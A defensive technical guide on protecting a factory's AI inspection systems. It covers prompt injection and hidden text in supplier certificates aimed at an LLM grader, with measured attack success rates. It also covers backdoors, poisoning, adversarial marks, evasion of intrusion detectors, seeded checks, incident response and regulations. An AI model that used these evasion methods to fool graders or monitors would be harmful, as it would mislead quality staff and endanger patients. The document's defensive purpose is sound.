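Park and colleagues told the model to separate claims it could verify from those it couldn't. In five cases where the model had previously accepted every false claim, acceptance fell to about zero. But the model had source code to consult, and the instruction can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. Retrieving several documents also helped, but only when the library contained a correct one. An attacker could weaken this defence by adding several false documents that agree with each other, though Park and colleagues didn't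 test that.

Unlike a system that has to follow the latest news on software weaknesses, the factory can restrict the library to standards and specifications that quality staff have approved and signed. The software can then check the signature and version before each use. This keeps out a false standard from a supplier or an intruder, but not one that a dishonest or careless approver has signed.

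### Comparing the displayed page with the extracted text

Hidden text works because people see the page while the model receives text extracted from the file. The factory can detect hidden text by turning each page into an image, reading the image with character-recognition software, and comparing the result with the extracted text. Lin recommends this check for journals. White or microscopic words appear in the extracted text but not in the recognised text. The check can also reveal a font that displays one character while the file stores another.

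Searching for suspicious words is a much weaker defense because attackers can disguise the spelling. When Collu and colleagues did this in one of their attacks, the attack still worked 79% of the time, compared with 93% for the original spelling.

The comparison must tolerate some differences because character recognition makes mistakes, and an attacker could try to keep a short instruction within that tolerance. Very faint text may also pass the check because it appears in both versions. The check doesn't protect against visible instructions, persuasive wording or false references. An attacker doesn't need to hide an instruction if nobody reads the certificates.

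The factory could instead give the model only the recognised text, so that invisible words never reach it. But a recognition error could turn a 3 into an 8, so important numbers should come from a separate data file.

### Separating instructions from content

The usual first step is to mark where the supplier's document begins and ends, and to tell the model to treat everything between the marks as material to assess. Li and colleagues compared several warnings in the small model Qwen3-4B by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the text. A boundary set out before the student's answer reduced attention to the attack by 54.5%, while warnings placed after the answer reduced it by only about 28% and 32%. Attention is a rough guide to what determines a verdict, but the result suggests putting the boundary first.

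A model can still ignore these boundaries because they are only words. A guard model is a separate program that checks the document for attacks before it reaches the grader. This table shows how often Li and colleagues' attacks still raised the score with each defence in place.

| Grader | Written instructions, with a warning | Written instructions, with a guard | Invented examples, with a warning | Invented examples, with a guard |
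|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 22.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 4.1% | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

The figures for the guard assume that every answer it flags then gets its correct score, which in practice means someone has to regrade it. The choice of guard also matters, because PIGuard, the one in the table, detected 78% of the attacks that used invented examples, while another detected only 3%, even though both recognised about 95% of the written instructions.

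False alarms are manageable. The published figures for written instructions imply that PIGuard flags about 0.4% of honest answers. If the factory receives 10,000 documents a year and ten contain such an attack, PIGuard would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 40 others. A person could check all the flagged documents in a few days.

A guard checks for signs of an instruction, so it does not protect against persuasive rewriting or false facts. Attackers can also adapt. Wang and colleagues report that one detection prompt worked well against fixed attacks but less well once the attacker could adapt to it.

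### Fixed output formats

The factory can restrict the model's reply to a short form, with "met" or "not met" for each requirement and the page where it found the evidence. Software rejects any reply that doesn't fit the form. This stops a crafted document from making the model send an email or write free text into the batch record.

Limiting the validator to a fixed set of answers doesn't stop a crafted document from getting a false "met", because "met" is one of the permitted answers. The Estonian grader could give only 0 to 3 points for each criterion, and the attack still raised its scores.

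A strict format that leaves out the model's explanation can even remove a useful clue to an attack. Li and colleagues noticed that after successful attacks, the explanation often included a remark about following new instructions. The factory should therefore keep a written explanation beside the fixed fields and scan it for such remarks, though a normal-sounding explanation does not rule out an attack.

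### Several different models

An attack designed for one model may fail on another, so the factory could combine the votes of several models. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against the small model Gemma-3-4B and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models.

That comparison overstates the committee's benefit because its baseline is the most vulnerable model. Voting helps only if most members usually resist the attack. If an attack fools each of seven models independently with a probability of 30%, it fools a majority about 13% of the time. With seven models as weak as Gemma-3-4B, it would fool a majority about 92% of the time, which is worse than using one such model. A factory should compare any committee with its best single model.

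The models in a committee aren't independent either. Maloyan found that up to 62.6% of attacks transferred from one open model to another, and *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that persuasive rewording also works on models the attacker didn't target. If the models share a library, a false reference document in it reaches all of them.

Because a wrong "accept" does more harm than a wrong "reject", the factory can accept a certificate only when all the models accept it, and send every disagreement to a person. The attacker then has to fool all the models, but people will have to check more genuine certificates by hand.

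Running the same model repeatedly is weak protection against crafted documents. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer and passed the answer to a person if the runs disagreed too much. In the simplest task, accuracy on the remaining answers rose from 77.4% to 81.1% as they allowed less disagreement. This removes cases where the model is unsure, but an attack that works every time produces ten matching wrong verdicts, so the answer is never passed to a person.

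### Checking facts and numbers with ordinary rules

A conventional program can settle many requirements without a language model. It can check that the certificate lists at least three batches, that each measured value is within its limit, and that the delivery number matches the order. For the supplier that tested two batches, the test is

2 ≥ 3

which is false however the report describes them. This makes rules the best defence against persuasive rewriting, which leaves the evidence unchanged. An instruction hidden in the text has no effect on them either.

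The numbers have to reach the program without passing through the language model, because a misled model could copy them wrongly. The simplest way is to have suppliers enter results in a structured form and to use the certificate only as supporting material. The limits should come from the signed specification, not from a document the model retrieved.

Rules can't detect a false measurement that lies within the limits. They also can't judge whether an explanation for a fault is convincing, which may be why the factory wanted a language model. The factory should use the model only for these questions, and if the rules and the model disagree, it should hold the delivery until a person reviews it.

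### Human review of a random sample

Some attacks will pass every automatic check, so people should also assess a random sample of the accepted documents and reach their own verdict before seeing the model's. They can then catch requirements that the model wrongly marked as met, even if they don't know what caused the error. The extracted text and the retrieved references can help explain it.

If the factory reviews 10% of its 10,000 documents, and one supplier has sent 20 crafted ones, the chance of picking at least one is

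1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Random review is good at finding a repeated attack, but it has only a 10% chance of finding a single crafted document. A person should therefore read every document whose wrong acceptance could seriously harm patients.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In Estonia's 2024 exam, 60% of the 96 appeals against human examiners' grades led to a higher score, according to Karjus and colleagues. Those were disputed cases, but they show why two reviewers should assess difficult documents separately. Good prose can persuade people too, and a reviewer who has only the certificate can't detect an invented measurement, so the factory has to test some of the delivered glass itself.

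## Detecting an attack and deciding which past decisions stand

Some attacks will get past every control on the vial line. The factory then has to notice the attack and decide which released vials are still safe to use. Good monitoring helps with both, because evidence that the line was working properly last Monday may spare the factory from recalling everything it made before then.

### What each kind of monitoring can see

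*FLDID* (Verma, Breslin and O'Shea, 2022) describes two main types of intrusion detection. Signature-based detection compares activity with patterns from known attacks, so it tends to miss new methods. Anomaly-based detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so it can detect new methods but also flags harmless changes. If the factory's computers generate a million events a day and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff will get 1,000 false alerts daily and will probably stop reading them.

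Attacks are easier to detect on a production line because its network traffic is so regular. The camera sends pictures, the line computer sends verdicts, and there is little other traffic. A simple rule that reports any new connection may therefore work better than a complicated detector.

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises organisations to monitor networks, physical access, staff activity, software settings and the work of outside service providers. On the vial line, these providers include the vendor's engineers, who log in remotely with valid passwords.

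File-integrity checks run every few minutes from a separate computer will soon detect a swapped model or program, but they will not detect a backdoor that was already in the approved version.

Access logs record which account opened which file. A reviewer might notice an account that read the whole test set at night, but a labeller who copies pictures while labelling them leaves the same log entries as an honest labeller. NIST also mentions deception technology. For example, the factory could create a decoy folder called "test set labels" that nobody needs for their work, so any attempt to open it is worth investigating.

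Unusual queries can reveal an attacker who is learning how the model reacts. If the camera took 100,000 pictures and the model scored 100,400, somebody submitted 400 from elsewhere. For the document grader, the equivalent sign is a supplier sending many slightly different versions of one certificate. This check won't catch an attacker who practises on a substitute model, because they send no queries to the real one.

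### Drift in pictures and decisions

Drift monitoring compares recent pictures and verdicts with earlier ones. On the vial line, it could track picture brightness, the average anomaly score and the number of rejects.

The speed of a change is a better guide to how urgently to investigate it than to what caused it. NSA and its partner agencies suggest that slow change is more likely to be ordinary drift and abrupt, dramatic change more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but a lamp can fail abruptly, and an attacker can raise a threshold a little each week.

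The line normally rejects about 492.5 defective vials a day, with a typical variation of 22. An alarm could sound whenever the count is more than three times that variation from the average, which means below roughly 426 or above roughly 559. If the catch rate fell to 80%, average rejects would drop to 400 and the alarm would sound on about nine days in ten, but a fall to 95% would go unnoticed.

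The upper limit would catch the filling contractor who hid a bad batch by printing dots on two-thirds of the vials, because 985 rejects is still twice the usual number. The contractor could avoid this alarm by marking 82% of the vials, which would bring rejects down to about 530. These limits assume a steady defect rate, but a real factory's rate probably varies, so its limits would have to be wider.

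### Misleading the detector itself

Many anomaly detectors are machine-learning models, so an attacker can craft inputs to mislead them. Much of the evidence comes from cars, whose components exchange short messages over a shared network called CAN. This network doesn't check who sent each message.

Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, tested five detectors on messages recorded from a real car. Each message had up to eight data values between 0 and 255. They used one of the detectors, a neural network whose internals they knew, to calculate small changes to these values, then tried the altered messages on all five. The table shows how many false "reverse light on" messages each detector missed under the strongest of three attack methods.

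| Detector | Unaltered messages | Each value changed by up to 1 | Each value changed by up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2% | 59% | 95% |
| Random forest | 2% | 39% | 93% |
| XGBoost | 2% | 53% | 93% |
| Extra trees | 2% | 15% | 50% |
| Neural network | 11% | 21% | 46% |

The two simpler methods had almost no effect in this test, so a factory that tried only those would have thought its detector was safe. However, Hossain and Moriano didn't show that the altered messages would still switch on the light, so some of the messages the detector missed may have been harmless. They also report that every altered message evaded the neural network in another scenario, but there were six of these messages, and the network had already missed all 88 unaltered attacks of that kind.

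*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) compares attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Detection performance fell by up to 60% when the attacker knew everything about the detector, 39% when the attacker had only its training data, and 43% when the attacker had only data from a similar car. Attackers with limited knowledge sometimes made their attacks easier to detect. Keeping the detector's design secret therefore helps, but not enough to rely on.

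Adversarial training can help here, with the same limits as for pictures. Longari and colleagues cite a study of another type of car network. In that study, an attack cut the share of malicious messages detected to 2%, and retraining brought it back to about 98%.

An attacker can also poison a detector. Kordi, Fortier and Miled (2026), in *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity*, point out that this is a particular risk for detectors regularly retrained on new data. If an intruder is already on the factory's network while the detector is learning what is normal, it may learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal. The factory should also keep simple rules such as hash checks, because no crafted message can make a swapped model file match the approved hash.

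### Attacks without a break-in

Intrusion detection does not flag a poisoned picture from the approved labelling firm or a vial with a crafted mark, because nobody has broken in. The picture comes from the right account, at the usual time, with a valid signature, and the vial arrives on the conveyor like any other.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, a coalition of companies and other organisations working on AI security, treats such cases as security incidents. Its examples include fake reviews in training data and a speed sign altered with tape. This broad definition makes sense because a response team that waited for evidence of a break-in might never respond to either.

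Both attacks eventually cause wrong verdicts. The factory can look for these directly by giving the line vials whose true condition it already knows.

### Seeded checks

Food companies already test metal detectors this way. FSIS (2020), the US food inspection service, describes checking a detector with a "seeded sample", a product containing a known piece of metal. On the vial line, quality staff could mix 20 known defective vials, or seeds, into each day's production and raise an alarm if the line accepts three or more of the seeds.

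If the catch rate is *c* and the line judges each seed independently, the chance of an alarm is

1 − [c²⁰ + 20(1 − c)c¹⁹ + 190(1 − c)²c¹⁸]

The three terms in brackets are the chances of zero, one and two misses. The last column of the table assumes that each day's vials leave before staff count the seeds.

| Catch rate | Chance of an alarm each day | Average days until an alarm | Missed defects released by then |
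|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 0.3% | 315 | (false alarm) |
| 95% | 7.5% | 13 | 331 |
| 90% | 32% | 3.1 | 155 |
| 80% | 79% | 1.3 | 126 |

A false alarm about once every 315 days is tolerable, especially as staff can check it quickly with 100 more seeds. A healthy line would miss one or two of them, and a line with an 80% catch rate would miss about 20.

The last column shows that a small fall in the catch rate can do more harm than a large one, because it takes longer to notice. Adding up the results over 30 days makes a small fall easier to detect. Of 600 seeds, the line should miss about nine at a 98.5% catch rate and 30 at 95%. An alarm at 18 misses would detect the weaker model about 99% of the time, with a false alarm in about one month in 200. However, 750 missed defects would have left the factory by the end of the 30 days, so the monthly total supplements the daily check but can't replace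 it.

An attacker who knows that seeds go through at eight o'clock can raise the threshold at nine. FDA's *Metal Inclusion*, guidance for fish processors, recommends testing metal detectors at the start and end of production, every four hours, and when conditions change. The vial factory should spread its seeds through the day at random times. It should also replace them regularly, since the vendor could train a model to recognise a fixed set, just as it could with a leaked test set.

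Seeds also create a risk, because even a healthy line accepts about 110 a year, and somebody has to remove them before they reach a patient. The factory could fill the seeds with water and give them a mark that only a separate reader before packaging can detect. Staff would count all 20 back each day and hold that day's vials if one were missing. The line computer shouldn't receive the reader's data, because an intruder who could recognise the seeds could make the line reject them and accept other cracked vials.

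This check would miss a backdoor that needs a trigger, because seeds from the quality department's cupboard don't carry the contractor's dot. The factory could improve its chances of finding one by taking 20 vials from the day's delivery, cracking them and confirming the cracks with a leak test. If two-thirds of the delivery had dots, the line would accept about 13 of these seeds. This wouldn't work against a contractor who knew which vials were defective and marked only those.

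### The first hours after an alarm

The factory should first stop automatic release. The shift supervisor should be able to do this without proof of an attack, because holding good vials for a day is much less harmful than releasing cracked ones. The line can keep running if every vial goes into quarantine.

In CoSAI's sample division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer carries it out, and legal staff give advice. On a vial line, the legal advice can come after the model is offline. The engineer shouldn't work for the vendor, because the vendor is a possible attacker.

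Some organisations let an intruder continue for a while to learn more. NIST warns that this delay can be dangerous, because the intruder may gain more access or reach other systems. The factory should consider such a delay only while all the vials are in quarantine.

Before anyone restarts or repairs a computer, staff should copy its memory, the running model, the settings and the logs, then record hashes of the copies. They should also keep the reject bin and turn off automatic deletion of old images. If the image store keeps images for only seven days, those from the first three days of a ten-day attack are already gone, and another day's images are lost every day.

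### Finding the earliest possible start

In this example, the factory runs no seeded checks. A separate computer compares the line's software with the approved version every ten days, and the latest comparison shows that somebody has altered the program that prepares pictures for the model. The altered program smooths away faint cracks, which lowers the catch rate to 80%.

Unless better evidence turns up, the factory has to assume that the attack began immediately after the comparison ten days ago, which is the last solid evidence that the program still matched its approved hash. The file's date suggests that the change happened four days ago, but an intruder can alter that date. The intruder may also have got in with another account before the unexplained login that appears in the log from seven days ago.

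In ten days the line inspected a million vials, of which about 5,000 were defective. The estimated number it wrongly accepted is

5,000 × (1 − 0.80) = 1,000

compared with 75 at the normal catch rate. With the daily seeded check, the alarm would probably have come on the first or second day, after 100 or 200 missed defects.

### Why the last trusted record sets the size of the recall

The factory doesn't know which accepted vials are cracked, so it has to account for every vial since it last had good evidence that the line was working:

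vials to account for = daily output × days since the last trusted record

| Last trusted record | Vials to account for |
|---|---|
| Yesterday | 100,000 |
| Ten days ago | 1,000,000 |
| Validation 180 days ago | 18,000,000 |

The attack may have lasted only an hour, but the factory can't exclude the other vials without a record to prove that. FDA applies the same principle to metal detectors. If product went through without a working detector, the processor should hold everything made since the controls were "last confirmed as functioning properly".

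A passed seeded check is weaker evidence than a matching hash, because a bad model can pass by luck. A model with an 80% catch rate passes on about 21% of days, but two days in a row only 4% of the time. After an alarm, the factory should therefore go back at least to the second most recent pass. If the catch rate had fallen only to 95%, the factory would need 39 passes in a row for similar confidence, so seeded checks can't date a small loss precisely.

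The record also has to cover the right kind of attack. A matching hash from yesterday is good evidence that nobody has swapped the model, but it can't rule out a backdoor that was already there when the model was approved. If there was one, the factory has to question every acceptance since the model went into service. If it knows what the trigger looks like, it can search the stored pictures for it and concentrate on the vials that carry it.

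### Re-examining what the line accepted

Acceptances made before the last trusted record can stand, unless the investigation finds a second, older attack. Acceptances made after that record need new evidence. Rejections can stand because a wrongly rejected vial harms no patient.

Stored pictures are the best source of such evidence in this example because the intruder altered the preparation program but not the original pictures. Staff can run the approved program and model on all million pictures, using a clean computer. This should find about 925 of the 1,000 missed defects and leave about 75, the number the factory would normally expect to miss. The factory can then look for those 925 vials if each has its own serial number; otherwise, it can only narrow the search to batches.

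The new verdicts may also shorten the recall. If they match the original ones for the first three days and then start to differ, the attack probably began on the fourth day, and the 300,000 acceptances from the first three days can stand. None of this works if somebody altered the pictures or put a crafted mark on the vials.

The factory can also test retained samples, which are vials it keeps from each day's accepted production. These can help confirm a serious problem, but there are too few of them to rule out a small one. Suppose the factory kept 300 a day, or 3,000 in total. At an 80% catch rate, about one accepted vial in 1,000 is defective. If all the defects are cracks, testing all 3,000 samples for cracks has a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, that chance would be 20% even if the line had worked normally. Finding none wouldn't clear the batches either, because there could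 still be about 1,000 defective vials in the million.

US drug rules require a thorough investigation of an unexplained discrepancy, even if the batch has already left the factory. The investigation must also cover other batches and products that may share the problem, according to eCFR's *Production record review*. NIST similarly warns that a superficial search of computers can leave an attack running undetected elsewhere. If the company has a second vial line with the same software, staff should examine it too, even if it has raised no alarm.

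For a document grader, the look-back is usually easier because the documents are still available. If someone added a false standard to the reference library 73 days ago, a factory that receives 10,000 certificates a year has to regrade about 2,000 of them. It still has to find any glass it accepted because of the false standard.

### Restoring the line and validating it again

The factory can now restore the approved program and model from a signed copy. NIST advises checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, because an intruder may have altered them too. Staff should compare the files with the hashes on the signed paper copy, especially if the intruder could have used the signing key. They also have to close the route the intruder used and replace any exposed passwords and keys. If a highly skilled intruder may have left something behind that nobody can find, NIST says the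 hardware may need to be replaced.

CoSAI suggests returning to an earlier model or a safe snapshot. The vial line deliberately rejects old versions, so two people would have to approve a new release containing the older files. An older model also won't help if it was trained on the same poisoned pictures. The factory then has to remove them and retrain the model on data it can still trust.

How much testing is needed depends on what has changed. If staff restored exactly the approved files and the camera and lamps are unchanged, a test with several hundred fresh seeds may be enough to confirm that the line works as before. A retrained model needs a full validation. If the attacker may have copied the old test set, that validation also needs newly collected vials. For the first week after restarting, the factory could use 100 seeds a day instead of 20.

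The factory should notify regulators and hospitals before this work is finished. The law sets some deadlines for telling regulators, and hospitals need to know quickly which batches to set aside. The factory should tell the vendor and the contractor enough to protect other customers, but keep details of the investigation private while either could be responsible. Hospitals also need a realistic estimate of the risk. In the ten-day example, about one accepted vial in 1,000 is defective, compared with one in 13,000 normally. A hospital with no other supply might reasonably examine its vials one by one and use the sound ones, while a hospital with another supply would return the whole batch.

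## Testing the defences and keeping the records regulators ask for

An ordinary validation test measures how well a model handles accidental defects. A model that passes could still be fooled by a dishonest filling contractor, so the factory also needs an attack test, in which people it trusts try to get cracked vials accepted.

### Setting the attacker's knowledge and budget

The factory should write down the limits of the test before it starts. Testers will probably find a mark that works if they have the model file and a year, but probably not if they have only an afternoon, so readers need to know the conditions to interpret either result. Realistic limits can be taken from the threat model, and for the vial line they might look like this.

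| Attacker the testers imitate | What the testers receive | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Filling contractor | Sample vials, and the verdicts on those they mark | 200 marked vials, four weeks |
| Contractor with leaked pictures | The same, plus the training pictures for building a substitute model | 200 marked vials, four weeks, unlimited trials on the substitute |
| Former vendor engineer | The model file and a description of every defence | Four weeks, unlimited trials |

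At least one group of testers should know the defences and be free to design attacks around them. If the testers don't know about a defence, a good result may only mean that they attacked the wrong thing. Khan and Krawczyk's protected inspection model lost about nine points of its ranking score when the attacker knew its defences and designed around them.

The weaker attackers are still worth imitating, because they are more common and the comparison helps the factory decide what to guard. If the contractor's marks work on 2% of cracked vials and the engineer's work on 40%, keeping the model file secret gives a lot of protection.

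The testers shouldn't work for the vendor, who wants the model to pass. They should also record failed attacks, since three successes in five attempts suggest a weaker defence than three in 5,000.

### Deciding what counts as a success

The approved model misses 1.5% of defective vials even without an attack. If the testers mark 300 cracked vials, the line will probably accept four or five of them whatever the mark looks like, and counting those as successful attacks would be wrong.

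To avoid this, the testers can run about 305 cracked vials through the line unmarked and keep the 300 or so that it rejects. They then mark those vials with the crafted pattern and run them again. A success is a vial that the line rejected without the mark and accepted with it. Some borderline vials will get a different verdict on a second run even without the pattern, so another group should carry a plain mark of the same size. If the line accepts nine of 300 vials with the crafted pattern and eight of 300 with the plain mark, the pattern has had no noticeable effect.

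Testers should also search for a good mark and measure how well it works in separate steps. The best of 200 marks will look more effective than it is, because its score is partly luck. The testers should choose their best mark, stop changing it, and print it on 300 new cracked vials. If the line accepts 120 of those, the mark's success rate is 40%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points.

### What 300 failed attempts prove

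Suppose the line rejects all 300. If each attempt really had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no success would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If 300 attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1%, the same as for the 300 factories that reported no attacks. One success in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. To lower it to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

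The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the testers tried ten patterns on 30 vials each. They have 300 results, but only ten patterns. If none of the ten worked, the 95% upper limit on the share of such patterns that would work is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Running one crafted certificate through the document grader 300 times tests the grader against only that certificate, while a contractor who can try a few dozen patterns may well find one that works.

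Even a 1% limit can be too high if the attacker gets many tries. A supplier who could submit 100 independent versions of a certificate, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. Testing 300 printed patterns provides no evidence about attacks that use a flickering lamp. It also doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the testers would have to guess the vendor's trigger to find one. The report should therefore name the kinds of attack that nobody tested, so that readers don't take 1% as the risk from all attackers.

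### Reporting ordinary and attacked performance together

No mark can trick a model that rejects every vial into passing a bad one, so a result under attack isn't enough to judge a model. The factory should report it with the ordinary catch rate and the number of good vials rejected. Here are three invented designs for the vial line, which receives 99,500 good vials a day.

| Design | Cracked vials caught, unmarked | Cracked vials caught, best mark | Good vials rejected a day |
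|---|---|---|---|
| Approved model | 98.5% | 60% | 995 |
| Model trained on attacked pictures | 98.1% | 85% | 3,980 |
| Approved model and leak tester | 99.9% | 96% | 1,490 |

All three meet the 98% requirement, and the weakness of the first design shows only in the third column. On these figures, the leak tester is the best choice because it stops more marked vials than retraining does and wastes fewer good ones. The 96% holds only if the mark doesn't affect the leak tester. The testers should check that too, by looking for ways to seal a crack temporarily.

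The factory should set the pass limits before it sees the results. Otherwise, its staff will be tempted to accept 60% because the line is already built.

### Testing the people and procedures

Controls that depend on people also need testing. To test the second labeller, quality staff could put 20 mislabelled pictures into a copy of the training data. If the labeller finds 18, the measured detection rate is 90%, but with so few pictures the true rate could be as low as about 72%. Staff have to list the mislabelled pictures beforehand and delete the copy afterwards.

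They can test the morning threshold check in a similar way. With all vials in quarantine, an authorised person raises the threshold without telling the line staff. If the staff take 20 hours to notice on a line that runs around the clock, a real attack would have left about 83,000 vials inspected at the wrong setting.

In penetration testing, hired specialists try to break into computers. The draft revision of PIC/S Annex 11 recommends it at regular intervals for critical systems that face the internet. It tests whether intruders can get into the network, but not whether a vial printed with a crafted pattern can fool the AI on the inspection line.

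The results of all these tests need protection, because a report with a picture of a working mark would save an attacker months of work. The factory can show the details to an inspector on site and give the vendor only what it needs to fix the model.

### Which official texts are binding

None of the European or US texts below sets a required number of attack attempts or a maximum success rate. They also differ in legal force.

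| Text | Status | Legal force | Treatment of deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Annex 11, revision | Draft from July 2025 | None yet; the 2011 version still applies | Covers deliberate changes to data and break-ins |
| EU Annex 22 | Draft from July 2025 | None yet | Covers unauthorised changes to the model |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Issued as a draft in January 2025 | Non-binding | Lists attacks specific to AI |
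| FDA cybersecurity guidance for devices | Final, February 2026 | Non-binding, but explains duties in US law | Asks makers to analyse the device as an attacker would |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law since 2024, applying in stages | Binding for high-risk systems | Names poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks |
| NIST's classification of attacks | Final, 2025 | Voluntary | Deals with nothing else |

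The two European annexes are part of the guidelines on good manufacturing practice. EU law requires drug makers to follow good manufacturing practice, and inspectors use the guidelines to judge whether they do, so a final annex carries much more weight than the word "guidance" suggests. Factories outside the EU that export to it must meet the same standard.

EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the final texts of both annexes to the European Commission. On 4 November, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, and the inspectors' group had another meeting planned for 25 and 26 November. The Commission still has to publish a final text before anyone can apply it, so in December 2026 a factory should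 plan with the drafts and expect changes.

### Draft Annex 22

The PIC/S draft covers only models that learned from data, no longer change during use, always give the same output for the same input, and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The vial model meets these conditions. PIC/S would keep models that continue learning on the line out of critical uses.

Before testing, an expert in the process has to approve the acceptance criteria, which must require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors caught 99% of defective vials, the factory's 98% requirement would be too low. The factory can only know this if it has measured its inspectors' accuracy, and Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, believes most organisations never have.

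The draft also allows separate criteria for subgroups, such as types of defect or sites. This is a simple way to add an attack test to the official validation, although PIC/S doesn't suggest it. The factory could define "cracked vials with unexpected print" as a subgroup and set a minimum catch rate for it. The test set would then have to contain enough of these vials to measure that rate reliably.

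Once the model is in use, the factory has to control changes to the model, the system around it and the objects it inspects. So if the contractor switches to a new ink, the factory must decide whether to retest the model and justify any decision not to. PIC/S also asks for regular monitoring of the model's performance and of drift in its inputs. Dots suddenly appearing on two-thirds of the vials would be such a drift, but the monitoring could detect it only if the factory measures something that the dots affect.

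Most of these clauses deal with errors rather than attacks. PIC/S gives a change in lighting as its example of what monitoring should detect, and it never mentions poisoning, backdoors or crafted inputs. Its closest requirement is for "effective measures" to detect any unauthorised change to the model. Comparing file hashes would meet that requirement but miss a backdoor that was already in the file when it was approved.

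Several clauses would still help against an attacker. The rules in section 6 that keep developers away from the test set protect equally well against carelessness and cheating. PIC/S also wants reviewers to examine which features of a picture led to each test decision. This review could expose a model that relies on the wrong part of the vial, but not one that reacts to a dot that appears in none of the test pictures.

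### The revision of Annex 11

Annex 11 covers all computerised systems in medicines manufacturing, whether or not they use AI. In the draft revision, PIC/S asks manufacturers to assess how vulnerable their data are to "deliberate or indeliberate alteration, deletion or loss", and how likely they are to detect it. Reviewers of audit trails should look for both deliberate and accidental changes.

Many of the requirements are ordinary computer security. Every user needs a personal account, and anyone who logs in to a critical system from outside the controlled network needs a second proof of identity. On the vial line, that includes the vendor's engineers. Networks need internal barriers, security updates must be installed promptly, and backups must be on a separate network so that one attack can't destroy both the data and its backup. The manufacturer remains fully responsible for work it leaves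 to a vendor, and must be able to explain the vendor's documents to an inspector.

In *Good manufacturing practice*, its announcement of an expert workshop on Annex 22 in mid-2026, EMA asks whether Annex 11 already covers tampering well enough and invites suggested wording. Annex 11 probably does cover tampering with computers well enough, but it doesn't adequately cover false labels from an authorised account or crafted inputs. A short addition to Annex 22 could close the gap by having manufacturers identify who could supply false examples or prepare a misleading input, and test the model against the methods those people would be likely to use.

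A general clause in the revision already says that PIC/S wants no increase in the overall risk of a process when a computer replaces manual work. A person checking vials would see a crack beside a printed dot. If the model misses it, the factory has added a risk that the old process didn't have, even if the model is better on ordinary vials. A regulatory inspector could reasonably ask for an attack test on that ground, but might not.

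The revision attracted more comments than Annex 22 did. In April, Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* that the drafters had sorted about 2,900 of them and expected to finish the review over the summer.

### Rules and guidance in the United States

FDA's guidance on medical devices deals with attacks on AI more directly. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary of the January 2025 draft, gives these threats:

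- data poisoning
- stealing a model or working out details from it
- inputs crafted to deceive a model
- data leakage
- overfitting
- bias that somebody introduces by manipulating training data
- a decline in performance after somebody changes the underlying data

The list includes overfitting, which usually happens by accident but also makes membership inference easier. It has no separate entry for prompt injection, which would count as a crafted input. FDA advises device makers to describe these risks in their applications and plan how to manage them. Hunton expected delays in finalising the draft after the change of president, so a manufacturer should check whether a final version has replaced it before citing it.

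FDA's cybersecurity guidance of February 2026 applies to devices with or without AI. It recommends a threat model, an analysis from the attacker's perspective, and a risk assessment that includes intentional and unintentional causes, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). The guidance doesn't require particular technical measures, but US law requires makers of connected devices to have a plan for dealing with security weaknesses. Following the guidance is a good way to show that they have one.

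Neither document applies directly to a vial line, but the binding US rules on drug manufacturing do, even though they long predate the use of such AI models. In April 2026, FDA sent a company a warning letter about AI-generated specifications and production records that had gone into use without proper review by its quality unit. Drapeau points out that FDA relied on an existing rule about that unit's duties. A factory can therefore break the law by using AI poorly even if no AI rule applies to it.

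### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, which is binding, makes the clearest legal distinction between error and attack. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, in a separate paragraph, to be resilient to attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, measures against such attempts must address poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

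Because the Act offers little practical help with compliance, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, turned Articles 9 to 15 into questions for developers. They also warn that anyone who builds a high-risk system on another company's model is responsible for the finished system, but may not get the information needed to prove that it complies.

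Under the original timetable, these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Because the dates have been changing, a manufacturer should check the current consolidated text of the Act rather than an older summary.

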